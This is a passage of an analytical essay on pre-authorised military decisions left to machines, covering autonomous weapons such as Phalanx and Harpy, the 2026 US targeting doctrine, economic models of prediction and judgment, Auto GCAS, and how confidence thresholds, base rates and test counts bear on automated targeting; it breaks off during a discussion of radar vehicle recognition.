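# When Military Decisions Can Be Made in Advance and Left to a Machine

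## What it means to decide before the event

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry to shoot down missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file, *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically searches for a target, evaluates it, tracks it, fires at it and checks whether it has destroyed it. People decide to shoot beforehand, first when they specify what kind of object the gun should fire at, and again when someone on the ship switches on the automatic mode. The gun then fires at whatever fits that description, and no sailor has to approve the shot.

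A *pre-authorised decision* is one that a person makes before the event and a machine carries out when stated conditions are met. Armed forces have long relied on such decisions. Homing torpedoes that steered themselves by rule date from the Second World War, and the Navy first installed the Phalanx in 1980.

### The four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses a method from economics to break a decision into four components. These correspond closely to what military writers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

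| Part | What it consists of | In the case of the ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Information about the world | The radar collects it during the attack |
| Prediction | Filling in missing information from the data | The gun's computer infers that a radar track is a missile |
| Judgment | Deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, and so what should happen in each situation | People settled it beforehand: a missile hitting the ship is far worse than a burst of wasted ammunition |
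| Action | Carrying out the choice | The gun fires |

Prediction here can be about the present as well as the future. A computer that labels a radar track "missile" is making a prediction, because the radar return does not include that label. A *situation* is one of the possible states of the world that the rule must tell apart, such as an incoming missile or a friendly helicopter.

The machine performs three of the four parts on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people can complete the fourth, judgment, in advance only if they can define precisely the conditions under which each action should follow. One judgment can then govern many cases. They give medicine as a civilian example. When a diagnosis points to one clear treatment, a software developer can program that treatment in advance, and the doctor has little to add. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between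 patients that it is better for the software to show its diagnosis to a doctor, who then makes a new judgment.

Distinguishing prediction from judgment also distinguishes two kinds of error. If the gun's computer mistakes a friendly helicopter for a missile and fires, its prediction has failed. The result is a *false engagement*, an attack by the machine on something its authorisers did not mean it to attack. If a machine correctly identifies an enemy aircraft an hour after a ceasefire began, its prediction is right but the judgment behind the rule is out of date. Better sensors would make the first kind of error rarer but would not prevent the second.

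The scheme fits a gun better than it fits some newer software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the company Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare", its term for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Software that ranks courses of action must apply some standard of better and worse. If nobody wrote that standard down, or nobody can say what it is, the software is applying a judgment that nobody authorised.

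### Who decides beforehand

Several people contribute to a pre-authorised decision, some of them years before the shot. The designer turns a general intention ("stop missiles") into conditions that a computer can check. The designer also chooses the *default action*, which is what the machine does when it cannot classify the situation. The default might be to hold fire or to alert a person.

A tester then finds out how well the machine tells the situations apart, and therefore how far to trust its predictions. Others may rely on that finding for a long time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed in September 2026 to field counter-drone weapons faster. Under the order, a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.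 This saves time, but it requires someone to notice when a change is material.

Legal reviewers decide whether forces may lawfully use the weapon and for what purposes. For counter-drone weapons, Hegseth's order allows ten days for this review, starting from the day the reviewers have the information they need.

Commanders decide what the machine is for on a given operation. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard this as the central act of judgment in war, and describe it as setting positive objectives and negative limits. For a weapon that fires by itself, the most important limits are the *authorised limits*, meaning the targets, area, period and number of engagements covered by the permission to fire.

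The last of these people is the operator, who switches the machine on and so decides that the place and time are of the kind the others had in mind. The operator's share of the decision can be large. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe a fighter pilot firing a missile that has not been assigned a particular aircraft. The missile flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters. Because this rule is crude, hitting the right aircraft depends on the pilot choosing the moment and direction of launch so that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view.

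Approving strikes one by one involves much the same roles as deciding in advance. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* lists analysts who verify the intelligence, legal teams who review it and commanders who make the final decision. These people judge one proposed strike, whereas those behind a pre-authorised decision rule on a whole class of cases, none of which has happened yet.

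### Approval, supervision and no way to intervene

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three arrangements by how much a person can still intervene once a machine is running. Each allows for decisions that people made earlier.

In one arrangement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", a person approves each target. Scharre and Horowitz include homing weapons here, since a person picks the target and the weapon only has to reach it. Their oldest example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. After a submarine crew fired it at an enemy ship, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on a pair of underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a propeller. The crew chose the ship at the time of the attack, but the rule "steer towards propeller noise" had been set earlier and did not distinguish that ship from others nearby.

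*Decision-support systems*, software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the choice to a person, also depend on decisions made in advance, though these are easy to overlook. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven, the AI platform US forces use in targeting, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check its output is eroding. These figures do not show how many strikes followed. But an officer who has no time to check a recommendation is relying on whoever decided, months before, which data the software should use and what should count as a target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises a similar worry, that the difference in pace between people and machines could let the technology drive human decisions even where the guardrails are tight.

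In *supervised operation*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defensive systems, including the American Aegis and Patriot air defences. Missiles and rockets arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, so the systems fire according to "pre-programmed rules determined by humans". Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent the next one. If so, the first shot depends entirely on what people decided in advance, however attentive the supervisor is.

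Finally, some weapons leave the human "out of the loop", so nobody can call them back or stop them. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. Whoever launches it knows the class of target but not which radar it will hit. Scharre and Horowitz believed in 2015 that the Harpy was the only weapon of its type in service. Just Security adds a recent candidate, the Russian V2U. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. Even these weapons carry out human choices. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a think-tank briefing for diplomats, notes that an autonomous weapon would still run on "programming instructions and rules of engagement written by humans".

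The arrangements differ in how much is left to a rule set in advance. The torpedo's crew left the steering to a rule, while whoever launches a Harpy also leaves the choice of target to one. The Pentagon uses the term *autonomous weapon system* for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Both the Harpy and the Phalanx in its automatic mode meet that definition, the Phalanx because it can fire without any action by the sailor watching it.

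How much people decide in advance depends on how they choose to use a weapon, not only on what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can perform an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The drone's owners could choose to authorise much more in advance.

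Official standards leave that choice fairly open. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several of them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while the American standard refers to appropriate levels of human judgment. None of these phrases specifies when a person must make the judgment.

### Narrow and open-ended tasks

Some tasks are much easier to decide in advance than others. A task is *narrow* when people can list beforehand the situations it may present, the options available and the measure of success. When restocking military spare parts, for example, stock is either above or below a set level, the choice is to order or wait, and success is a full shelf at a reasonable cost. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and peacetime bureaucracy has already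 structured the work.

An *open-ended task* is one whose situations, options or measure of success cannot be listed beforehand. Commanding a campaign is the standard example, because the enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for, and political leaders may change their minds about what counts as winning. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave strategy and command to people for this reason, and because the data are usually poor.

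They also describe mixed cases. When the goal is clear but the data are thin, automation is risky; a weapon might, for example, fire on civilians or friendly forces by mistake. When data are abundant but the judgment is hard, as in intelligence work, they would have software assist and people decide. They base their argument on economics and military history and do not test it by experiment. The argument does explain why asking whether a machine can do military work as a whole is too coarse a question.

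A task can also look narrow when a commander approves it and become broader later. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation also allows the drones to hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

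An earlier decision can stand in for a present one only if at least three conditions hold. The machine must meet a situation that its authorisers thought of, it must recognise that situation, and the authorisers must still want, when the weapon fires, what they wanted when they wrote the rule. The case of the scattered tanks fails the first condition, and the ceasefire case fails the third.

Advance decisions should, however, be compared with the decisions people actually make in combat, often with limited information and little time. Scharre and Horowitz complain that arguments about autonomous weapons sometimes assume an idealised form of human control. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on what a computer has inferred about it, typically from radar. A sailor with a few seconds to react to a fast missile may well choose worse than a group of engineers, lawyers and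 officers who had months to decide.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The United States is now preparing to rely more heavily on advance decisions. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces determine what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported on it in June, in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under such systems, humans would supervise actions rather than approve them. The revision also states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

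The same drafters warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. They also call for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, which the doctrine does not contain. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had issued deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

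A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future. But the official did not specify which decisions count as critical. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, a gun that selects and fires at missiles by itself, unless the Pentagon does not count it as an AI technology.

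## Writing the judgment down as a rule

A written rule applies one judgment to many cases, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this also changes who decides. If a rule covers every case, an organisation has reason to concentrate decisions at the top, so that "the commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute". If it does not, each new prediction requires a new judgment, which a junior officer close to the event may have to make.

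Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether people can define the judgment and by how much reliable data the machine has.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation has the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

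More sensors and better records can move a task from the right-hand column to the left, but moving it from the bottom row to the top requires people to settle what they want. An intelligence agency with perfect data on a rebel leader's movements would still have to decide whether it preferred the leader dead, captured or negotiating.

The examples in the table are whole branches of military work, and most branches contain tasks of every kind. Planning an air campaign involves difficult judgment, but calculating the fuel for it does not. Even so, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect few wartime tasks to fall in the top left cell. In a later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that good data and clear judgment may be scarcer in war than in the commercial settings where machine learning has done well.

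### What a judgment is worth

The table does not show how much anyone would lose by automating the wrong task, but an economic model gives a way to estimate it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb developed the model with civilian business in mind in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). Goldfarb is also a co-author of the table.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses between two actions. The safe action has the same value, S, in every situation. The risky action has value R in some situations and r in others, where R is greater than S and S is greater than r. For a ship's gun, holding fire would be the safe action and firing the risky one. R would be the value of shooting down a missile, and r the value of shooting down a friendly helicopter.

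Before anyone has thought through a particular situation, there is a chance v that the risky action, such as firing, is the right one. This is different from the chance that a missile is coming. In this model, judgment is the work of finding out whether the risky action is right.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank refuses the payment if it knows it is fraudulent and approves it if it knows it is honest. If the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to pay a thief. Working out those payoffs is judgment. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this, but others dispute that claim about AI.

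The designer of a weapon needs the same numbers, because a computer that classifies radar tracks is seldom certain. In the model, firing is better than holding fire only if the probability that the shot is right exceeds (S − r)/(R − r). Suppose R is 10 and S is 0. If r is −10, the gun should fire at anything that is more likely than not to be a missile. If r is −90, it should fire only if the computer is more than 90% sure that the target is a missile. Any confidence threshold in the software therefore implies a view of how bad a mistake would be, even if the engineer who chose it did not consider that.

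Judgment also takes time. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that in each period the decision-maker has a chance λ of working out the answer, and that a payoff which arrives one period later is worth only a fraction δ of what it was. The share of the payoff that survives the delay, on average, is

j = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

This share of the payoff can be called the live-judgment factor. If each period of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value, an officer with a 13% chance of settling the matter in any one period preserves about 60% of the payoff. In a faster fight, where each period removes half, the same officer preserves about 23%.

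Agrawal and colleagues then number the possible situations from 1 to N and divide them according to what people and machines know about each.

| Situations | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to k | The machine recognises the situation and a rule already gives the best action | vR + (1 − v)S |
| k+1 to m | The machine recognises the situation, but a person has to judge it live | j × [vR + (1 − v)S] |
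| m+1 to N | The machine cannot tell these situations apart and takes the default action | S |

Someone who knows the right answer takes the risky action in the share v of situations where it pays, and the safe action in the rest. This is why the average payoff is vR + (1 − v)S. The bad payoff r drops out, because nobody who knows the answer would choose it. If A, B and C are the total probabilities of the three groups, from top to bottom, the value of the whole arrangement is

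V = A × [vR + (1 − v)S] + j × B × [vR + (1 − v)S] + C × S

The formula leaves out the effort of writing the rule. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how a judgment gets into a machine, so the formula understates the effort that situations 1 to k require. For a weapon, that includes the work of designers, testers, lawyers and commanders.

### Two illustrative tasks

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves: R is 10, S is 0, v is 0.5 and the live-judgment factor is 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues assume that, for someone who knows nothing about the situation, the safe action is on average at least as good as the risky one, so r must be −10 or lower. Knowing the right answer is then worth 5 on average.

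| | Routine task: probability | Routine task: value | Unpredictable task: probability | Unpredictable task: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule gives the answer | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A person judges live | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The machine takes the default action | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 4.45 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

An armed force that removed the officer from both tasks would lose the live judgment that supplies about 10% of the value of the routine task and about 64% of the value of the unpredictable one.

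The speed of war is a good reason to automate a task only if somebody can write the rule for it. Many advocates of automation argue that war is becoming too fast for people. In the model, a faster pace makes the officer less useful but does not bring any more situations under a rule. If the pace rises until the live-judgment factor falls from 0.6 to 0.23, the routine task is still worth about 4.17, but the unpredictable task falls from 1.40 to about 0.85.

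Better AI recognition creates work for people before it removes any. Suppose engineers improve the machine so that it recognises situations with a combined probability of 0.10 that it previously could not tell apart. If people judge those situations live, the value rises by 0.30. If someone later writes a rule for them, it rises by another 0.20. Agrawal and colleagues also expect better AI to create work first, and they add that organisations may then study the live judgments and program them. A force that recorded how its officers ruled on hard cases could use those records to draft its next rule.

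Agrawal and colleagues also speculate that people make rules for the situations they face most often, because they learn from repetition what works. This describes stock control better than ship defence. Missile attacks on any one ship are rare, but navies could settle their response in peacetime because hardly anyone disagrees about the payoffs. Agreement about payoffs may therefore matter more than frequency for military rules.

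A rule can also help in the situations that need live judgment. Agrawal and colleagues compare programming to writing a contract, and quote the economist Jean Tirole's point that a contingency can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. A buyer and seller could easily have linked their price to the cost of oil, but perhaps neither thought of it. The brigade that sent drones against a tank formation could likewise have foreseen that the tanks would scatter. Agrawal and colleagues also cite the economist Herbert Simon on employment contracts, which often say who has the right to decide because nobody can list every action in advance. An order to a machine can do the same by telling it to stop and ask the brigade commander if the formation breaks up.

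### The default-action problem

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from their model that the most complex tasks may be "more, not less, amenable to automation". When a task is so complex that neither a machine nor a person can tell which situation has arisen, the person has nothing to exercise judgment on and will fall back on a default or a rule of thumb, which a machine can also follow.

This seems to contradict Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, in which people have the advantage where data are sparse and judgment is difficult. Two features of the model explain most of the difference.

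The model assumes that only the machine recognises situations, so if the machine cannot tell two situations apart, neither can the person. On a real ship, an officer may know from the day's flight schedule that a helicopter is due, or be able to reach the pilot by radio. Alerting a person is a sensible default when the person can get information that the machine lacks and has time to do so. This is often not possible when impact is seconds away.

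The other is the safe action, which has the same payoff S in every situation. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this simplification is harmless because only the difference between the two actions' payoffs affects their results. They are right about whether a machine can carry out a default. But a commander also needs to know how much harm the default will do, and in war holding fire may be disastrous, for example when an unidentified track closing on a ship is a missile.

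Suppose, in the invented example, that holding fire does an average of 10 units of harm in the situations the machine cannot tell apart and still does none in the others. The value of the routine task falls only from 4.45 to 3.95, because such situations are rare in it. The value of the unpredictable task, where they are common, falls from 1.40 to −4.60.

Making firing the default improves on holding fire only if a wrong shot does limited harm. If a wrong shot loses 10, firing at unidentified tracks averages zero, because half the shots gain 10 and half lose 10, while holding fire averages −10. But if some of the tracks are airliners, a wrong shot might lose 30, and firing then also averages −10. Either default is easy to program, but in this case neither is safe. The surprising result holds only where at least one default is tolerable.

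The model is also harder to apply to war because it does not include an enemy. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as a single-agent model, in which the probability of each situation does not depend on anyone else's choices. An enemy who learns that a gun holds fire on tracks it cannot classify has a reason to build missiles that are hard to classify. If the gun fires on such tracks, the enemy can send cheap decoys to use up its ammunition, or try to lure it into shooting something its owners will regret hitting. Either way, the enemy raises the probability of the situations the rule handles worst.

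The default therefore deserves as much thought as the rest of the rule, and it can vary with the situation. A navy might set its guns to hold fire on unidentified tracks in a strait full of civilian traffic, but to fire on them in an empty stretch of ocean during a war. The captain, who knows where the ship is, would choose between the two settings before the danger arose.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

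The US Air Force uses a detailed written judgment that involves no weapon in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). This software takes the controls just before a fighter pilot would fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots sometimes do this because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes, known as controlled flight into terrain, account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014.

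The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground. The software then returns control to the pilot.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in Air Force magazine, describes a 2016 training flight on which a student pulled more than 8 g in a turn and lost consciousness. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "Two, recover" over the radio and got no response. Software on the student's F-16 levelled the aircraft and made it climb, with less than four seconds to spare.

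The system's designers worked to three requirements, which Shapiro gives in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions. It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to keep it from hitting the ground.

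Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among its priorities. The designers' judgment is written into this ranking, which settles in advance conflicts that would otherwise arise in flight. The software delays a recovery because starting earlier, though it would leave a wider margin above the ground, would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. The designers also ruled out more violent manoeuvres, which might save an aircraft that a 5 g pull could not but might also injure the pilot or overstress the airframe. They accepted that these limits would allow some preventable crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the share of fatal F-16 ground collisions that the system can prevent at 98%.

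LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, propose adapting the idea to light civilian aircraft. They explain that a safety device should avoid interfering with the pilot unnecessarily, because civilian pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily and so lose their protection.

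LeClair and colleagues also make the priorities precise enough to test. The system does harm if it creates a risk of collision where there was none. It is only a nuisance if it works as designed but acts when it doesn't need to, and no danger could follow if the pilot ignored it. An engineer can use these definitions to classify what happened in a recording of a flight, which would be hard with only the words "do no harm".

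#### Who has the last word

Pilots can override the system, but its developers did not find it easy to decide how freely. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so an early test team let them override the software at any time. Testing then showed that even a slight push on the controls in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below the minimum altitude the software was meant to maintain. A disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way. After these findings and discussions with F-22 test pilots, the team changed its mind about an unlimited override.

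According to Lockheed Martin, the version in service has an override, although the recovery works without any action by the pilot. LeClair and colleagues want civilian aircraft to have a manual disconnect as well, because the software may occasionally act in error. An override lets the pilot stop a mistaken recovery, but the pilot could also cancel one that was needed. The designers also have to decide in advance whether to include an override, based on which mistake is more likely in the few seconds available.

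The US Navy has built a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) explains that the system first gives visual and audible warnings and acts only if the pilot does not respond. Because these Hornets have manual throttles, the software works through the flight controls alone. Navy testers flew 16 flights over flat desert and mountains solely to check that the system would not step in when it should not. The Navy planned to start fitting it to the fleet in 2026. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS itself on the newer Super Hornet and on the Growler, an electronic-warfare aircraft.

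#### The record

Engineers had a working version of Auto GCAS by the early 1990s, about two decades before it entered service. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of how it interpreted its accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study behind it listed accidents without the number of hours flown. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Better mapping also helped bring the system into service, but the delay was partly due to a mistaken view of the payoffs.

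Testers finished a campaign of 103 flights in 2010, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system's first save in service came during a steep strafing attack, when the software pulled the aircraft up a split second before it would have hit the ground. The designers had already weighed the target against the aircraft, so nobody had to do it during the attack.

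The most inclusive official count is in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), which reports that the Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s by April 2022. On undated pages, Lockheed Martin lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, and the Air Force Research Laboratory lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

The totals differ partly because officials disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three F-22 incidents. In 2020, the software rescued a disoriented pilot who was upside down and diving at about 600 mph over Alaska. In 2016, over the Gulf of Mexico, it only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. In 2021, over the Pacific, it took control from a pilot who had gone into a dive while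 looking for another aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska incident, after a review by a Defense Department safety office.

Designers can also write the same judgment in different ways. On the F-16 and F-35, the software works out the recovery height from the terrain below, while on the F-22 the pilot sets a minimum altitude in advance and the software acts to keep the aircraft above it. The F-22's method is simpler, but it leaves part of the rule to the pilot, who has to choose a sensible minimum for the flight.

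Auto GCAS belongs in the top left cell of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. It has plentiful data from a terrain map and the aircraft's own position, and nearly everyone agrees that a pilot should not hit the ground by accident. It also has an unusually good default, because when the software detects no imminent collision, it leaves control with the trained pilot who is already flying. If an automated gun holds fire, there may be nobody else who can do its task in time. The system's record is good evidence that people can write some life-and-death judgments down in advance. It is weak evidence about weapons, because an enemy, unlike terrain, may try to fool the software, and because weapons can kill people who never agreed to the risk.

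### Asking two officers

A simple way to test whether a judgment is ready for a machine is to give two competent officers the rule and a list of situations, have them write down separately what the machine should do in each one, and check whether all their answers match. The list should include situations the machine won't be able to identify, so that the test also covers the default action. The rule's author should not write the list or explain the rule to the officers, because the machine won't have that help either.

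Suppose the rule for a gun guarding an air base is "shoot down any drone that crosses the fence". Two officers will both fire at an unknown drone heading for the fuel store. They may well disagree about whether to fire at a drone that crosses the fence on its way out, one of the base's own drones returning with a failed identification signal, or a drone whose wreckage would land on patients in the field hospital.

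The disagreement over the departing drone comes from a vague word, which the author can fix by stating whether "crosses" covers both directions. People disagree about the drone above the hospital because they differ on how much risk to patients is worth accepting to stop it. Rewording the rule won't resolve that until a commander with the authority to decide has done so.

Agreement between two officers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because officers with the same training may share the same mistake, and neither can give an answer about a situation missing from the list. It helps to have someone who thinks like the enemy write part of the list.

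Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot is not pulling up. That rule would probably pass the test. The order to attack the tank formation would probably fail once the tanks had scattered. Even the word "save" failed a version of this test, when two safety offices counted different totals for the same three F-22 flights. Where the officers disagree, the machine should leave the decision to a person if there is time. If there is not, a commander has to decide the answer before anyone switches the machine on.

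## Testing whether the machine can recognise the situation

A machine may apply a rule to the wrong object even when two officers would read the rule the same way. US Patriot air-defence batteries did this in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table lists this as the danger of combining a defined judgment with sparse data. Testers have to measure how accurately the machine tells situations apart, and a commander has to decide how accurate it must be.

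### How sure the machine must be

Suppose a gun's computer gives a radar track a probability p of being hostile. A false engagement costs F, and a threat that the gun fails to shoot at costs M. If the gun fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F, because the track is harmless with probability 1 − p. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F/(F + M)

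If F is 300 and M is 100, the gun should fire only when p is above 300/400, or 0.75. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so a commander can set the threshold by saying how many missed threats would be as bad as one false engagement, without putting a value on a life or a ship. An answer of three gives a threshold of 0.75, and an answer of 99 gives 0.99.

This is the economic model's threshold with F in place of S − r and M in place of R − S, and it applies even if holding fire is safer in some situations than in others.

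M should include only the harm that the shot would prevent. If a second layer of defence would probably stop the missile anyway, M is small and the first layer should fire only on strong evidence. A last-ditch gun such as the Phalanx has no further layer behind it, which justifies firing on weaker evidence.

The formula also requires p to be a real probability, so about three-quarters of the tracks the computer scores at 0.75 should turn out to be hostile. Engineers call such scores *calibrated*, and a classifier can lose its calibration when conditions change. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* gives an example from 2021. Air Force developers had trained an experimental program to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the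 time but reported 90% confidence.

Even if the commander had set a sensible threshold of 0.75, the weapon would have fired on those scores. At the true probability of 25%, each shot would have had an expected loss of 225, against 25 for holding fire.

### Rare threats and false alarms

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on both how common threats are and how good the classifier is. The table shows how a classifier that catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would handle a million tracks in two different places.

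| | Half of all tracks are hostile | One track in 10,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 500,000 | 100 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 495,000 | 99 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 500 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 99.9% | about 9% |

The machine is the same in both columns. Where threats are rare, there are so many harmless tracks that even with a tiny error rate, the machine flags ten of them for every hostile one it flags. Statisticians call the share of hostile tracks the *base rate*.

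Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the right-hand column, the classifier labels 99.9% of all tracks correctly, slightly more than in the left-hand column. A machine that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would label 99.99% correctly. A commander who hears that a system is "99.9% accurate" should ask what share of its alarms will be right where the ship is going.

With a threshold of 0.75, firing at every flagged track makes sense only if at least one in about 330 tracks is hostile. That may be true during a missile attack, but it is very unlikely in a busy strait in peacetime, which is a good reason to leave the automatic mode off there.

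Engineers could instead improve the classifier. To justify firing where one track in 10,000 is hostile, they would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from one in 1,000 harmless tracks to about one in 30,000. Or they could use the machine to select tracks for a person to review. Reducing a million tracks to 1,100 is a great help to someone who has time to look at them, even though most of the 1,100 are harmless.

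Trials on test ranges tend to hide the effect of base rates. Targets are expensive to fly and range time is short, so testers have reason to fill a trial with threats. A classifier may perform very well in those conditions and then be deployed where most contacts are civilian, such as airliners and fishing boats.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. For large n, that chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

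To show that the machine's error rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in all to support the same claim. To show a rate below one wrong flag in 30,000, they need about 90,000 trials without an error.

By this measure, the 1,670 automatic recoveries in the ground-collision system's 2010 test campaign support a failure rate below about one in 560. That is ample evidence for a device that acts when the pilot would otherwise die, but it would be weak evidence for a gun that has to judge thousands of harmless tracks a week.

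A navy can cheaply test the gun's software on harmless traffic by running it with the gun disconnected and recording every track at which it would have fired. Realistic threats are much harder to supply. Showing that the gun misses fewer than 1% of incoming missiles takes about 300 realistic missiles, and the gun must hit every one.

The sum is valid only for independent trials, and 30,000 pictures of the same few trucks are not 30,000 independent trials. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a study of radar images, does not split its pictures at random between training and testing. Two images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates, so a random split would put almost the same picture in both sets and inflate the score.

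The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand error-free trials over a calm sea are very little evidence of how the machine will handle a storm, a new radar or a coast full of wind turbines. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. Simulation allows many more trials, but its designers have to know the critical scenarios beforehand and recreate them faithfully, so it will not reveal a cause of failure that nobody thought to include.

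### Recognition outside the test conditions

Recent research on synthetic-aperture radar shows how large the gap can be. This radar images the ground from a moving aircraft, by day or night and through cloud, so it is attractive for finding vehicles. For more than 25 years researchers have tested their software on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and the software now scores about 99%.

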